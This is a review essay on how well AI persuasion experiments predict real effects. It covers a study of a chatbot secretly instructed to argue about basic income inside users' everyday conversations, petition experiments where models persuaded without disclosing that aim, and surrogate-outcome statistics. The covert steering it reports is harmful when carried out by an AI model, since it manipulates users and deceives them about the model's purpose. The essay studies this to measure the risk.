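The figure for AI comes from the experiments with the public and the debaters. In a separate experiment, AI beat the canvassers by 5.9 points. The debaters had researched the questions in advance and stood to win up to £1,000, so they probably did not lose for lack of effort.

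The AI models wrote 294 words per message, while the debaters averaged 54. When the researchers held the models to roughly the debaters' length and typing speed, factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the models did no better than the coached debaters. Much of the AI advantage therefore seems to depend on people reading a lot of argument, and people who aren't in a study would probably have less patience for it.

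Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues describe getting people to sustain discussions with AI outside a survey as a "critical bottleneck," and Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues say that a 14-minute exchange is hard to reproduce without payment. In the peer review file for Lin and colleagues' *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), a referee points out that people who agree to spend several minutes with a chatbot may be unusually open to its arguments, and that distraction or cynicism could weaken the effect in a real campaign. According to a Nature Asia press summary (2025), Lin and colleagues' participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them. This could bias the result in either direction, including downward if the warning put people on their guard.

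### Eight weeks with a covert persuader

Until late 2026, this was mostly an argument about what might happen. Then *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) measured the effects of both a paid conversation and persuasion during ordinary use, with the same pool of people, issue and questions.

They built their own chatbot service, with web search, file uploads and a voice mode, and emailed invitations to nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. About 4,400 enrolled. People who already used a chatbot could bring over a summary of their preferences from it. For the first four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do weekly tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the service and come to trust it. (Average trust rose slightly, from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.)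 The team then randomly divided the 3,160 people who had remained active into three groups:

- The covert group, with 1,422 people, used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against each person's own view of universal basic income, a policy of regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone.
- The control group, with 1,106 people, used the same chatbot without the instruction.
- The overt group, with 632 people, also used the unmodified chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

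The eight weeks ran from early August to late September 2026. Participants earned $4 for each week they held at least ten conversations, on any subject. The main difference from a survey experiment is that the researchers did not pay people to talk about the policy, though they still paid them to use a chatbot.

A hidden instruction allowed the chatbot to bring up basic income in conversations that already touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty. It could add one or two sentences for or against the policy, at most once per conversation, and was not to raise the subject without a natural opening. For people with no prior view, the side it argued was chosen at random.

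Everyone answered three questions in the final survey, each on a five-point scale: whether the government should provide a basic income, whether it should pay all adult citizens about $1,500 a month, and whether every citizen should have a guaranteed income that is enough to live on. The researchers standardized and averaged the answers, and scored the result so that a positive number meant movement toward the chatbot's side. After answering, participants had a short chat inside the survey and answered the questions again. The overt group's chat was an argument about basic income, while the others chatted about their impressions of autumn.

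| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude (SD) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95 percent interval (SD) | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift on the five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the eight weeks. Its effect was similar in size to those in earlier survey experiments. If answers on a 0 to 100 agreement scale have an SD of 25 to 30 points, the 9.4-point average in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues is between 0.31 and 0.38 SD. So the gap can't be due to voters who were unusually hard to persuade.

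The covert effect is barely statistically significant. The registered test was one-sided, meaning it tested only for movement in the predicted direction, and it gave a p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05. The change in support for the $1,500 payment is indistinguishable from zero, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7 percentage points.

Four-fifths of each group answered the final survey, so dropout is unlikely to have distorted the comparison. However, the sample had about three registered Democrats for every Republican, and only a tiny fraction of the voters who received an email signed up. It is hard to say whether this raised or lowered the measured effect. People willing to try an unknown chatbot for three months may trust AI more than most, but the participants were also more likely than most registered voters to have voted, and regular voters may have firmer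 opinions.

### How seldom the subject came up

The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter basic income at least once, but after five weeks only a third had. On September 9 they added an economics story to the news digest shown to each user, and a week later they put suggested topics about money and the economy on the home page. They made both changes for all three groups, so the comparison remained fair. By the end, 60 percent of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income. At the earlier pace, reaching that share would have taken another 11 weeks.

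The mid-study changes make the result less representative of ordinary use, but they help the researchers' argument because they steered users toward the economy and still failed to reach four in ten of them. Overall, the chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations.

Velez and colleagues also asked one of the three questions every week. The weekly differences between the covert group and the others ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no upward trend, and none was statistically significant. If the arguments had a cumulative effect, the estimates would probably have risen, particularly in the last weeks, when exposure almost doubled. But a single question is a noisier measure than three, and an effect that grew from zero to 0.03 SD could easily have gone undetected.

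### Why the covert effect was so much smaller

Rare exposure is the obvious explanation, and the complier effect, which covers only people who heard the argument because of their assignment, shows how far it goes. The hidden instruction raised the share of people who had at least one conversation in which the chatbot argued its assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than 60 percent because some mentions of basic income didn't argue that side, and because it covers only people who answered the final survey.) Dividing the average effect by the difference in exposure gives

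0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD.

The calculation assumes that the instruction affected attitudes only through those conversations. If a neutral mention also moved a few people toward the chatbot's side, the estimate of 0.07 SD is somewhat too high. The interval around that estimate runs from about zero to 0.14 SD.

The overt conversation moved people by 0.36 SD, about ten times the effect in the covert group. Rare exposure accounts for only a factor of two in that gap, because if everyone in the covert group had heard the argument and responded like those who did hear it, the covert effect would have doubled to about a fifth of the overt one.

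Most of the rest probably comes from a weaker dose. In a typical covert conversation, the sentences that named basic income came to 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who saw the covert argument at all saw it in about 2.7 conversations on average, which suggests they read roughly 150 words of it over eight weeks. That is about 70 percent of what someone in the overt group read in one sitting, but the effect was only a fifth as large. The number of words therefore can't be the whole explanation either. A person who asks for help with a budget and finds two sentences about basic income at the end of the reply has no reason to think about them. In the overt chat, the participant had to answer, and the chatbot could respond to the answer.

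The earlier survey experiments support this account. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that each additional factual claim in a conversation was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and a passing remark has room for one or two. Their participants moved 6.1 points after reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o, compared with about 9 points after a conversation with it.

Velez and colleagues also looked for a dose effect in their own data. They replayed each person's conversations from the first four weeks to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of participants with the most predicted openings later averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, and the third with the fewest averaged 0.78, yet the effect was no larger in the first group. The researchers take this as evidence that the message had little effect even when people received it. This evidence is fairly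 weak, because if every covert conversation had contributed equally to the 0.034 SD effect, the two groups should have differed by only about 0.03 SD, and the experiment was too small to detect that reliably.

The two groups also differed in when they were surveyed. The overt group answered the questions straight after its conversation, whereas someone in the covert group might have last read an argument for basic income in August. Among the quarter of respondents whose conversations had offered an opening within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.10 SD and the complier effect 0.14, about two-fifths of the overt figure. These people were not a random subset, and the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the data. Still, it suggests that the "ten times" figure partly reflects the covert effect having faded by the time of the survey. Velez and colleagues had planned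 another survey four weeks later, which would have shown how much of the overt group's 0.36 SD effect remained, but they dropped it once the covert effect turned out to be small.

Two other explanations, that the models were poor persuaders and that covert persuasion doesn't work, seem less likely. In a test before the launch with 1,000 people from the survey site Prolific, single conversations about basic income with the same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, shifted attitudes by 0.56 and 0.82 SD. Covert persuasion also had an effect when the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a secretly slanted chatbot. Attitudes moved by 0.17 SD, five times the main covert effect, and the obvious difference is that these participants had been asked to discuss the subject.

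### An old discrepancy

Carl Hovland's *Reconciling Conflicting Results Derived from Experimental and Survey Studies of Attitude Change* (1959) described this gap long before chatbots. Experiments on persuasion regularly changed many people's opinions, while surveys of people who had encountered persuasive messages in daily life found that few had changed their minds. One of his explanations was that an experiment has a captive audience, whereas people in daily life choose what to read and hear, often favoring what they already agree with.

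Barabas and Jerit (2010), in *Are Survey Experiments Externally Valid?*, compared survey experiments with real events that gave people the same information. In March 2007, they told a random subset of two national samples that the trust fund of Medicare, the US health program for older people, would run out in 2018. The next month, the program's trustees made a similar announcement, which the news media covered. The researchers asked the same questions before and after the announcement. They did the same in 2008, when the government introduced a new citizenship test.

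In the survey experiments, the information increased people's knowledge and changed their attitudes, but the real announcements had no discernible effect on the public as a whole. The researchers also compared people who were likely to have seen the coverage with people who were unlikely to have seen it, and estimated its effect as the difference in how much the two groups' answers changed. These effects were still smaller than in the survey experiments, and some went in the opposite direction. The result is close to that of the complier calculation for chatbots, but the comparison is weaker because people weren't randomly assigned to follow the news. Regular news readers, for example, may have already known that Medicare was in trouble.

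Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013), in *Comparing Contemporaneous Laboratory and Field Experiments on Media Effects*, removed some of that doubt by randomly assigning 12,000 registered voters around Tallahassee, Florida, half to a laboratory experiment and half to a field experiment. The laboratory group was invited to a university campus for $30, and a random half of those who came read four political stories from the local newspaper. In the field experiment, a random half of the households got a free Sunday subscription to the same newspaper, which they could read or throw away, and everyone in the field experiment was mailed a questionnaire. The two groups answered the same questions at about the same time.

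The effects were significantly larger in the laboratory, especially for opinions with an obvious link to one of the stories. The gap narrowed when the delay between the newspaper and the questions was more similar in the two settings, which fits the evidence on timing from the chatbot experiment. A remaining weakness is that people who, for $30, will drive to a campus and park may differ from people who fill in a form at home, and randomly assigning the invitations doesn't fix that. Velez and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing both the covert and the overt group from people who had already spent a month on the same service, and they had logs of who had seen the argument.

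### What a more determined persuader could do

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that chatbots pose to democracies. Their evidence supports this well for a company that quietly steers its users, but it is much less informative about a chatbot that argues openly, such as one that a campaign sends to voters by text message. The effect of that kind of chatbot depends on the share of people who reply and how much it persuades them. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion would cost $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving would be useful to a campaign, but it is far smaller than survey experiments might suggest.

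Covert persuasion could also have a larger effect than 0.034 SD. The instruction was deliberately cautious, and a second model deleted closing paragraphs in which the mention of basic income looked forced. The chatbot was also worse at arguing against basic income than for it, and often acknowledged the policy's benefits first. Because most participants supported the policy, 64 percent of the covert group got this weaker version. The estimated effect was 0.057 SD for opponents, whom the chatbot argued toward basic income, and 0.022 SD for supporters, whom it argued against it. A less cautious instruction might have moved people further, but even this one made users slightly more likely to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them and slightly less willing to keep using it.

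The researchers gave the models a written instruction but did not train them to persuade. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, such training raised persuasiveness by as much as 51 percent. A gain of that size would raise the covert effect from 0.034 to about 0.05 SD (0.034 × 1.51), still about a seventh of the overt effect. The lack of training is therefore a weaker objection than it first appears, unless training would also teach a model to find more openings or to bring users back to a subject.

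Participants knew they were in a study, and the consent form mentioned that they might see persuasive information. They had used the service for only a month before the treatment began, while many people have used ChatGPT for years. The estimated effect was larger among those who trusted the service (0.060 SD, compared with 0.021 SD among the rest), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

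The experiment tested only one issue, basic income, chosen because few Americans have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in talk about work and money. Both should have made it easier than most issues for an AI to sway people on. Economic problems appeared in 1.8 percent of conversations on the service and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. A company could find more openings by slanting answers on many subjects at once, which this experiment didn't test. Velez and colleagues point out that this would also give outside auditors many more chances to notice.

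The most serious reservation is that people's habits are changing. Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues show that in the last week of September 2026, about 0.5 percent of American conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These shares are small, but they wouldn't have to grow much to change the result. Since an overt conversation moves attitudes by 0.36 SD, a chatbot that had one with a tenth of its users would produce an average shift of about 0.036 SD, as much as the eight weeks of covert argument did. Velez and colleagues expect people who bring up politics to be the most engaged, and so the hardest to move. That may be true of people who like to argue about politics, but it is less obviously true of people who ask a chatbot whom to vote for because they don't know.

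The objection to paid conversations applies less to the feed experiments, because a platform that demotes hostile posts changes what users see whether or not they bring up a topic. It applies much more directly to the chatbot experiment by Kim and colleagues, where participants talked to the chatbot only as part of a survey.

Velez and colleagues object to the setting in which others have used attitude scales, but nothing in their chatbot experiment counts against the scales themselves, and they used one as their own endpoint. Answers to the same three questions hardly changed in eight weeks but shifted by half a point in one conversation, so an insensitive scale can't explain the small covert effect. The researchers tried to translate their results into votes by counting support for the $1,500 payment as a yes in an imaginary referendum, but the 21-point swing from the overt conversation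 is still a change in survey answers, recorded minutes after the chatbot finished making its case.

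## The case that attitudes are poor stand-ins for behaviour

Velez and colleagues had to imagine a referendum to turn their results into votes. Critics of attitude scales see this as a weakness of nearly all the research. They hold that ratings matter to society only if they predict behaviour, such as how people vote, what they share and whom they help. On this view an attitude scale is a surrogate outcome, which researchers measure in place of behaviour on the assumption that effects on attitudes predict effects on behaviour. That assumption needs evidence, and researchers have collected little of it for most scales in AI experiments.

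### Surrogates in medicine

Medical researchers often care about survival, which can take years to observe, so they have long experience with surrogate measures. Many patients have irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, and doctors hoped that drugs suppressing these beats would prevent sudden deaths. A trial in the late 1980s tested this on patients whose irregular beats had responded to the drugs, so the drugs were a success by that measure. But after an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 taking a placebo (3.5 percent).

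In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions that would rule out such mistakes. *Informed decision‐making*, a paper on methods for evaluating surrogates, quotes his requirement that a surrogate "yield unambiguous information about differential treatment effects on the true endpoint." His key condition is that once we know a person's surrogate, knowing which treatment they received tells us nothing more about the true outcome. If T is the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the true outcome, then

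P(Y | S, T) = P(Y | S).

The surrogate must also predict the outcome, and a treatment that changes the surrogate must change the average outcome. The heart drugs almost certainly failed to meet the key condition, because a patient on one of them and a patient on a placebo would have had different prospects even with equally regular heartbeats.

In a feed experiment, Prentice's condition would require that, among people who rate the opposing party at, say, 40 degrees in the final survey, those whose feeds had fewer hostile posts behave exactly like those whose feeds didn't change. This could easily be false, because someone who sees fewer insults has fewer to reshare, whether or not their feelings have changed. In that case, the thermometer would miss part of the effect on behaviour.

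*Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments* (Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways a surrogate can fail. The treatment may affect the outcome without going through the surrogate, or something else may influence both the surrogate and the outcome, which makes them look more closely connected than they are. In the worst case, known as the surrogate paradox, a treatment improves the surrogate, and people with a better surrogate have better outcomes, but the treatment still makes outcomes worse.

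### Correlation between people and between treatments

A natural defense of attitude scales is that people with different attitudes behave differently. Even where this is true, it doesn't show that changing the attitude would change the behavior. Suppose that some people are more even-tempered than others, and write U for a person's temper. Let S be their warmth toward the other party, Y the civility of their behavior, and T a new feed (1 for people who have it, 0 for the rest). Suppose also that

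S = U + bT and Y = cU + dT.

In a survey of people without the new feed, each extra degree of warmth is associated with c extra units of civility. If the feed raises warmth by b, a researcher relying on that survey would predict that civility rises by c × b. The survey contains no information about the true gain, d. With c = 0.5 and b = 2, the researcher would predict a gain of 1 unit even if the feed changed nobody's behaviour and d were zero.

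Prentice's condition fails here as well. Suppose two people both rate the other party at 40 degrees, but only one has the new feed. The feed raised that person's rating by two degrees, so that person has the worse temper and will behave less civilly. Randomly assigning the feed doesn't solve the problem, because temper is not randomly assigned.

To replace one outcome with another, researchers therefore need a second kind of correlation, between a treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the true outcome. Each randomized comparison supplies one data point, so estimating this correlation takes many comparisons. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* (Buyse, Saad and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from breast cancer in which the two correlations differ widely. Some patients get drugs before surgery, and in some of them the tumor has disappeared by the time surgeons operate. In 12 trials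 with 11,955 patients, those whose tumors had disappeared later had setbacks such as a recurrence or death at less than half the rate of the others. But the treatments that made more tumors disappear did not reliably prevent more setbacks. Their effects on the tumor explained only 3 percent of the variation in their effects on setbacks (95 percent interval 0 to 25 percent).

Blood pressure has a much better record as a surrogate. The guidelines for medical trials by Manyara, Davies and colleagues, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* (2024), cite an analysis of 123 trials of blood pressure drugs with 613,815 participants. The larger the reduction in blood pressure, the larger the reduction in strokes, heart failure and deaths. Surrogates this good seem to be uncommon. The guidelines also cite a review of cancer trials in which the correlation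 between effects on the surrogate and effects on survival was 0.85 or more for only 23 percent of surrogates, and 0.7 or less for 52 percent.

A surrogate that works for one set of treatments can also stop working. In advanced colorectal cancer, early trials suggested that a drug's effect on how long the disease stayed in check explained 98 percent of the variation in its effect on survival, but the figure fell to 46 percent in a later, larger set of trials. Buyse and colleagues suggest that such a link can weaken as more treatments become available after a relapse. Politics probably has a similar problem, because a campaign that sees its support slipping in the polls will spend more to win it back, and votes may then not match the attitudes measured earlier.

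### Combining several measures

Several short-term measures may together capture an effect that no single one does. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine two sets of data. In the experiment, researchers know who received the treatment and how everyone scored on the short-term measures, but they don't have the long-term outcome. In a second dataset, they have the short-term measures and the long-term outcome, but they don't know who received the treatment. They use the second dataset to predict the outcome for a person with short-term scores s and background x:

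μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x].

This prediction is the surrogate index. The researchers calculate it for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups' averages.

Suppose a team wants to know whether a calmer feed stops people from ending friendships over politics. In a long-running survey, each extra degree of warmth toward the other party is associated with a 0.1-percentage-point drop in the share of people who end a friendship during the next year, and each extra point of general trust with a 0.2-percentage-point drop. If the feed raises warmth by 2 degrees and trust by 1 point, the index implies a drop of 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4 percentage points in that share.

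This holds under three assumptions. First, treatment assignment must be unrelated to likely outcomes among people with the same background, which randomization ensures. Second, the feed's whole effect on friendships must pass through warmth and trust, as Prentice's condition requires. Third, people with the same scores and background must be equally likely to end a friendship in both datasets. This could fail if the survey comes from a quiet year and the experiment from an election campaign. Athey and colleagues show that researchers cannot test the assumptions with these two datasets, which don't record both the treatment and the outcome for anyone.

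They tested the method on a job training program at four sites in California, for which they had all the data. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and used the other three to predict them. The prediction, based on employment, earnings and welfare records from the first six quarters, came close to the measured effect over nine years, with standard errors 35 percent smaller. They want researchers to build a library of indices that have passed such tests. The result is encouraging, but the surrogate was an early version of the outcome, and having a job after one year is much closer to having a job after nine than a thermometer rating is to keeping a friend.

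An advertising example in the same paper is closer to experiments on AI. Clicks on an informative advertisement may predict purchases well. If the company switches to clickbait, clicks rise but sales don't, because people click without being interested in the product. Similarly, when developers tune a chatbot to raise agreement ratings, the tuning could favor anything that raises them, including changes that have no effect on what people do.

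### Attitudes and acts

Social psychologists doubted that attitudes were good stand-ins for behaviour well before statisticians formalized surrogacy. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread in the United States, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the country with a Chinese couple. They visited about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. LaPiere later wrote to the same businesses to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and more than 90 percent of the 128 that replied said they would not. His *Attitudes vs. Actions* (1934) became the standard example of a gap between what people say and what they do. The comparison is imperfect, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the front desk, and may not have pictured a well-dressed couple with a white companion.

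Allan Wicker's *Attitudes versus Actions* (1969) reviewed several dozen studies that had measured attitudes and behaviour in the same people. The correlations between the two were seldom above 0.3 and often near zero. A correlation of 0.3 means attitudes account for 9 percent of the variation in behaviour.

Later researchers found that how well an attitude predicts an act depends heavily on how closely the question matches the act. In a 1979 study by Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard, women's attitudes toward birth control in general correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill over the next two years, compared with 0.57 for their attitudes toward using the pill during those two years. A feeling thermometer is a very general question, so this research gives little reason to expect it to predict any particular act well. Whether it predicts democratic conduct is a separate dispute.

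All these figures are correlations across people. Even a correlation of 0.57 does not show whether a leaflet that improved women's attitudes toward the pill would have led more of them to take it.

### Petitions and donations

Until recently, experiments on AI persuasion measured almost only attitudes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured attitudes and actions in the same experiments. Its two studies collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults recruited through Prolific, some of whom took part in both.

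The researchers assigned each person one of eight real petitions, run by organizations such as the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament and the Woodland Trust. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organization on seven-point scales, chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes on average, and gave the ratings again. The researchers instructed the model to persuade participants to sign without revealing this aim. The comparison group chatted with a model about a neutral subject such as recycling.

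Participants who then said they were willing to sign could go to a separate website, where they had to enter their name and email address, agree to receive messages from the organization and press a button to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. They also gave participants opportunities to raise or direct money.

| Action | Effect of the persuasive conversation |
|---|---|
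| *First study, September 2025 (8,000 responses)* | |
| Signing the petition | +12.8 percentage points |
| Keeping a donation with the organization instead of switching it to another charity | +11.3 percentage points |
| Giving away part of a study bonus of £0.50 to £4 | +4.9 percent of the bonus, about 8 pence |
| Clicking up to 100 times to raise 3 pence per click | +2.3 clicks |
| *Second study, March 2026 (9,950 responses)* | |
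| Signing the petition | +19.7 percentage points |
| Directing a 25-pence donation to the organization | +6.1 percentage points |

The effect on clicking came partly from a single petition, about child poverty, and was not statistically significant without it. Actions that required money or effort from participants seem to have changed less than signatures did, although the two cannot be strictly compared because of their units.

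In the second study, the conversations changed behavior more than twice as much as attitudes, measured in SDs. They raised support for the petition by 0.15 SD and signing by 19.7 percentage points. The SD of a yes-or-no outcome is at most 0.5, so the rise in signing is at least 0.197 / 0.5 = 0.39 SD. These results contradict the common suspicion that people will readily change their answers on attitude scales but not what they do.

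The researchers then asked whether the conversations that changed attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The first study had 15 versions of the conversation, combining five AI models with three kinds of instruction. Across these versions, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second study, which compared eight persuasion strategies, the correlation was 0.18. Neither is distinguishable from zero.

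Information seems to explain much of the mismatch. In the first study, instructions to give facts about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for instructions drawn at random from a pool of 200. Signing rose by 12 percentage points with the facts and 13 with the random instructions. In the second study, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change attitudes but produced the smallest rise in signing, 16.2 points. Letting the model choose among all the strategies produced the largest rise, 23.7 points. Helping people make a concrete plan to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly large commitments raised it by 20.6.

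Conversations in which participants said they had learned more had larger effects on support for the petition (correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 in the two studies), but not on signing it (−0.15 and −0.16).

The conversations also changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, but increased signing mainly among those who had. The researchers checked whether this was because supporters were already near the top of the seven-point scale, and found that it did not account for the difference. They compare it to the distinction in election campaigns between persuasion, which wins over opponents, and mobilization, which gets supporters to the polls. If this is right, an experiment that measures only agreement will tend to miss mobilization. The finding that X's algorithm left party hostility unchanged, for instance, would be compatible with an effect on how many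 partisans donated or volunteered.

### What the low correlations can show

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues write in their abstract that they saw "no evidence of a correlation," and in one of their headings that the two kinds of change "are uncorrelated." The abstract is right, but the heading is too strong, because each correlation comes from only a handful of points, however many people stand behind each point. An approximate 95 percent interval can be calculated by converting the correlation r to z = arctanh(r), adding and subtracting 1.96 / √(n − 3), where n is the number of points, and converting back. With n = 15, the interval runs from about −0.47 to 0.55. With n = 8, it runs from about −0.60 to 0.79, which is consistent with nearly anything from a misleading scale to a fairly good one.

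The points themselves are also noisy. The researchers' test for differences in signing between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.4, whereas identical strategies would give about 7 on average. This implies that roughly (22.4 − 7) / 22.4 = 69 percent of the variance between strategies was real and the rest was noise. That much noise would shrink a true correlation of 0.7 to about 0.7 × √0.69 = 0.58, well inside the second interval. The first study had only about 430 people in each version of the conversation, so its points are probably noisier still. These data make it unlikely that the seven-point scale is as good a surrogate as blood pressure, but they don't show whether it is useless or mediocre.

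A low correlation is also more likely when one of the outcomes barely varies. All eight strategies raised signing by between 16.2 and 23.7 points, whereas their effects on support ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 SD. If most forms of encouragement work about equally well on signing, no measure taken beforehand could rank them well.

The result on information is stronger evidence than the correlations because it compares large groups of people. In the second study, about 1,000 people heard facts about the issue and 7,000 heard one of the other strategies. The rise in signing was about 4 points larger among the 7,000, and the standard error of that difference is at most 1.7 points. A campaign that chose its chatbot by attitude ratings would therefore probably have picked one of the least effective approaches. That choice would have raised signing by 7.5 points less than the best strategy, a loss of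 about a third of the achievable effect.

The same experiments give some support to a more modest use of attitude scales, which is to test whether a persuasive AI can influence people at all. On average, support and signing both rose in both studies, so the ratings alone would have led to the right conclusion. But some of the eight strategies had no significant effect on attitudes, even though all eight raised signing by at least 16 points each. A safety evaluation based on ratings alone might have judged those strategies harmless.

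### Other evidence on whether the two move together

The comparison of AI with expert persuaders ranked everyone by attitude change, so it faces the same doubt. Its researchers, aware of this, added an experiment with real money. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose canvassers had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. After a conversation with a canvasser or an AI model, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a non-political chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.4 pence and the AI by 17.2 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, by 6 percentage points, and those who gave also gave more.

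AI beat professional canvassers at changing both attitudes and donations, as one would expect if attitudes were a decent guide to behaviour. However, the two comparisons used different treatments. The researchers instructed the models to supply facts about a policy in the attitude comparison. In the donation comparison, they instructed the model to explain what each gift would achieve, because that approach had worked in the petition experiments. They had already stopped relying on attitudes to decide how to get people to act, so the result is little evidence of what would have happened if they had continued.

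Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, report a clearer mismatch between belief and behaviour. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, with no consistent advantage for the truth. When participants wrote mock social media posts, however, the conversations against the theory had a large beneficial effect on the posts, while those for it had little effect. Someone who measured only belief would conclude that the two kinds of conversation were about equally powerful, and would probably overestimate how much misinformation the conversations promoting the theory would spread. The posts were never published, though, and people may write more carefully for researchers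 than for friends.

The largest body of evidence is against this case. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) examined 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a persuasive message, to see whether designers can test messages on attitudes or intentions when testing them on behaviour is too difficult. It found that the messages' relative effectiveness was "strikingly similar" across attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues cite the paper among research showing that effects on attitudes and behaviour do not always correspond, but its main finding counts against their conclusion.

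The two results may be compatible. O'Keefe compared variations of a message, while the petition experiments compared whole conversations in which a model could seek a commitment, adapt to objections and help someone plan. Several of these strategies aim directly at getting a signature and can succeed without changing anyone's opinion of the petition, which in Prentice's terms is a direct effect that bypasses the surrogate. An attitude scale may therefore be reasonable for comparing two versions of the same argument but poor for comparing an argument with a direct attempt to get people to act.

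### Replies from defenders of the scales

Defenders can point out that the behavior in these experiments is not much like the behavior that worries people. Signing a petition took about a minute, during a survey people were already being paid to complete, and the donations came from money the researchers had just given them. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say it is not yet known whether the effects extend to higher-stakes behavior such as vaccination. Demand effects could also inflate signing as well as ratings, since a participant who guesses what the researchers want can sign to please them as easily as move a slider. Asking for an email address makes this a little less likely, because the organization will later contact anyone who signs.

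A petition signature is also a surrogate if the real concern is whether AI will change policies or election results. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, counts the donation experiment among the evidence that AI is extremely persuasive in studies, but argues that there is no sign of such persuasion outside them. If he is right, switching from ratings to petitions wouldn't have closed the gap between study results and real-world effects. Critics of attitude scales would need to show that small acts in a survey predict large ones outside it, using the same kind of evidence they ask for from the scales.

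Small acts are easier to measure than the actions that matter most because they are more common. Even resharing was too rare in the reranking experiment on X for the researchers to be sure of an effect, and political violence is far rarer. If researchers counted only important behavior, they would often have nothing they could detect. A mediocre surrogate may be better than that if they describe it as one. For medical trials, Manyara and colleagues recommend stating in the abstract that the main outcome is a surrogate and naming the outcome it replaces. Researchers who run experiments on AI could easily do the same.

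Defenders can also argue that some feelings matter in themselves, and the medical definition supports them. Manyara and colleagues define a surrogate as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient "feels, functions, or survives," which counts feelings among the outcomes that matter. Loneliness is clearly one of these. If a month with a chatbot makes people lonelier, that is a harm even if they go out just as often, and their own answers are probably the most direct evidence of it available. The argument is weaker for partisan hostility, because most of the concern is about what hostile people will do, and weakest for policy opinions. Hardly anyone thinks that agreeing with basic income is good or bad for a person in itself, so persuasion experiments depend the most on attitudes being good surrogates for behaviour.

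Researchers who want to use policy attitudes as a surrogate for behavior could test them with many more treatments. Estimating a correlation near zero with a 95 percent interval of about ±0.2 would require roughly 100 different treatments, each measured on both attitudes and behavior. At 1,000 people per treatment, that is 100,000 participants. This would be a large study, but the 2025 persuasion experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues already had 76,977.

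## What a feeling thermometer measures and what it predicts

The feeling thermometer has already had a smaller test of this kind. In 2024 a large team published an experiment comparing how 25 treatments affected ratings of the other party, support for undemocratic behavior and a choice with real money. The results are easier to interpret if we know what goes into a rating, because two people who feel the same way about a party can rate it quite differently.

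### Personal habits of rating

Wilcox, Sigelman and Cook (1989) examined feeling thermometer ratings of social groups in the 1984 ANES and found that some respondents gave higher ratings overall, while some used a wider range of the scale. Respondents' opinions of the groups explained part of these differences, but other characteristics also predicted them. The researchers concluded that adjusting for these differences was probably useful in studies of people who support conservative groups, and perhaps unnecessary for liberal groups.

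A simple model shows when such habits matter in an experiment. Write a person's answer as

Y = A + S + e,

where A is their attitude, S is their habit of rating high or low, and e is random noise. Someone with S = 10 gives every group 10 degrees more than a person with the same attitudes and S = 0. Because chance decides who gets the treatment, generous raters end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. Apart from noise, the difference between the groups' averages is then

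(effect of the treatment on A) + (effect of the treatment on S).

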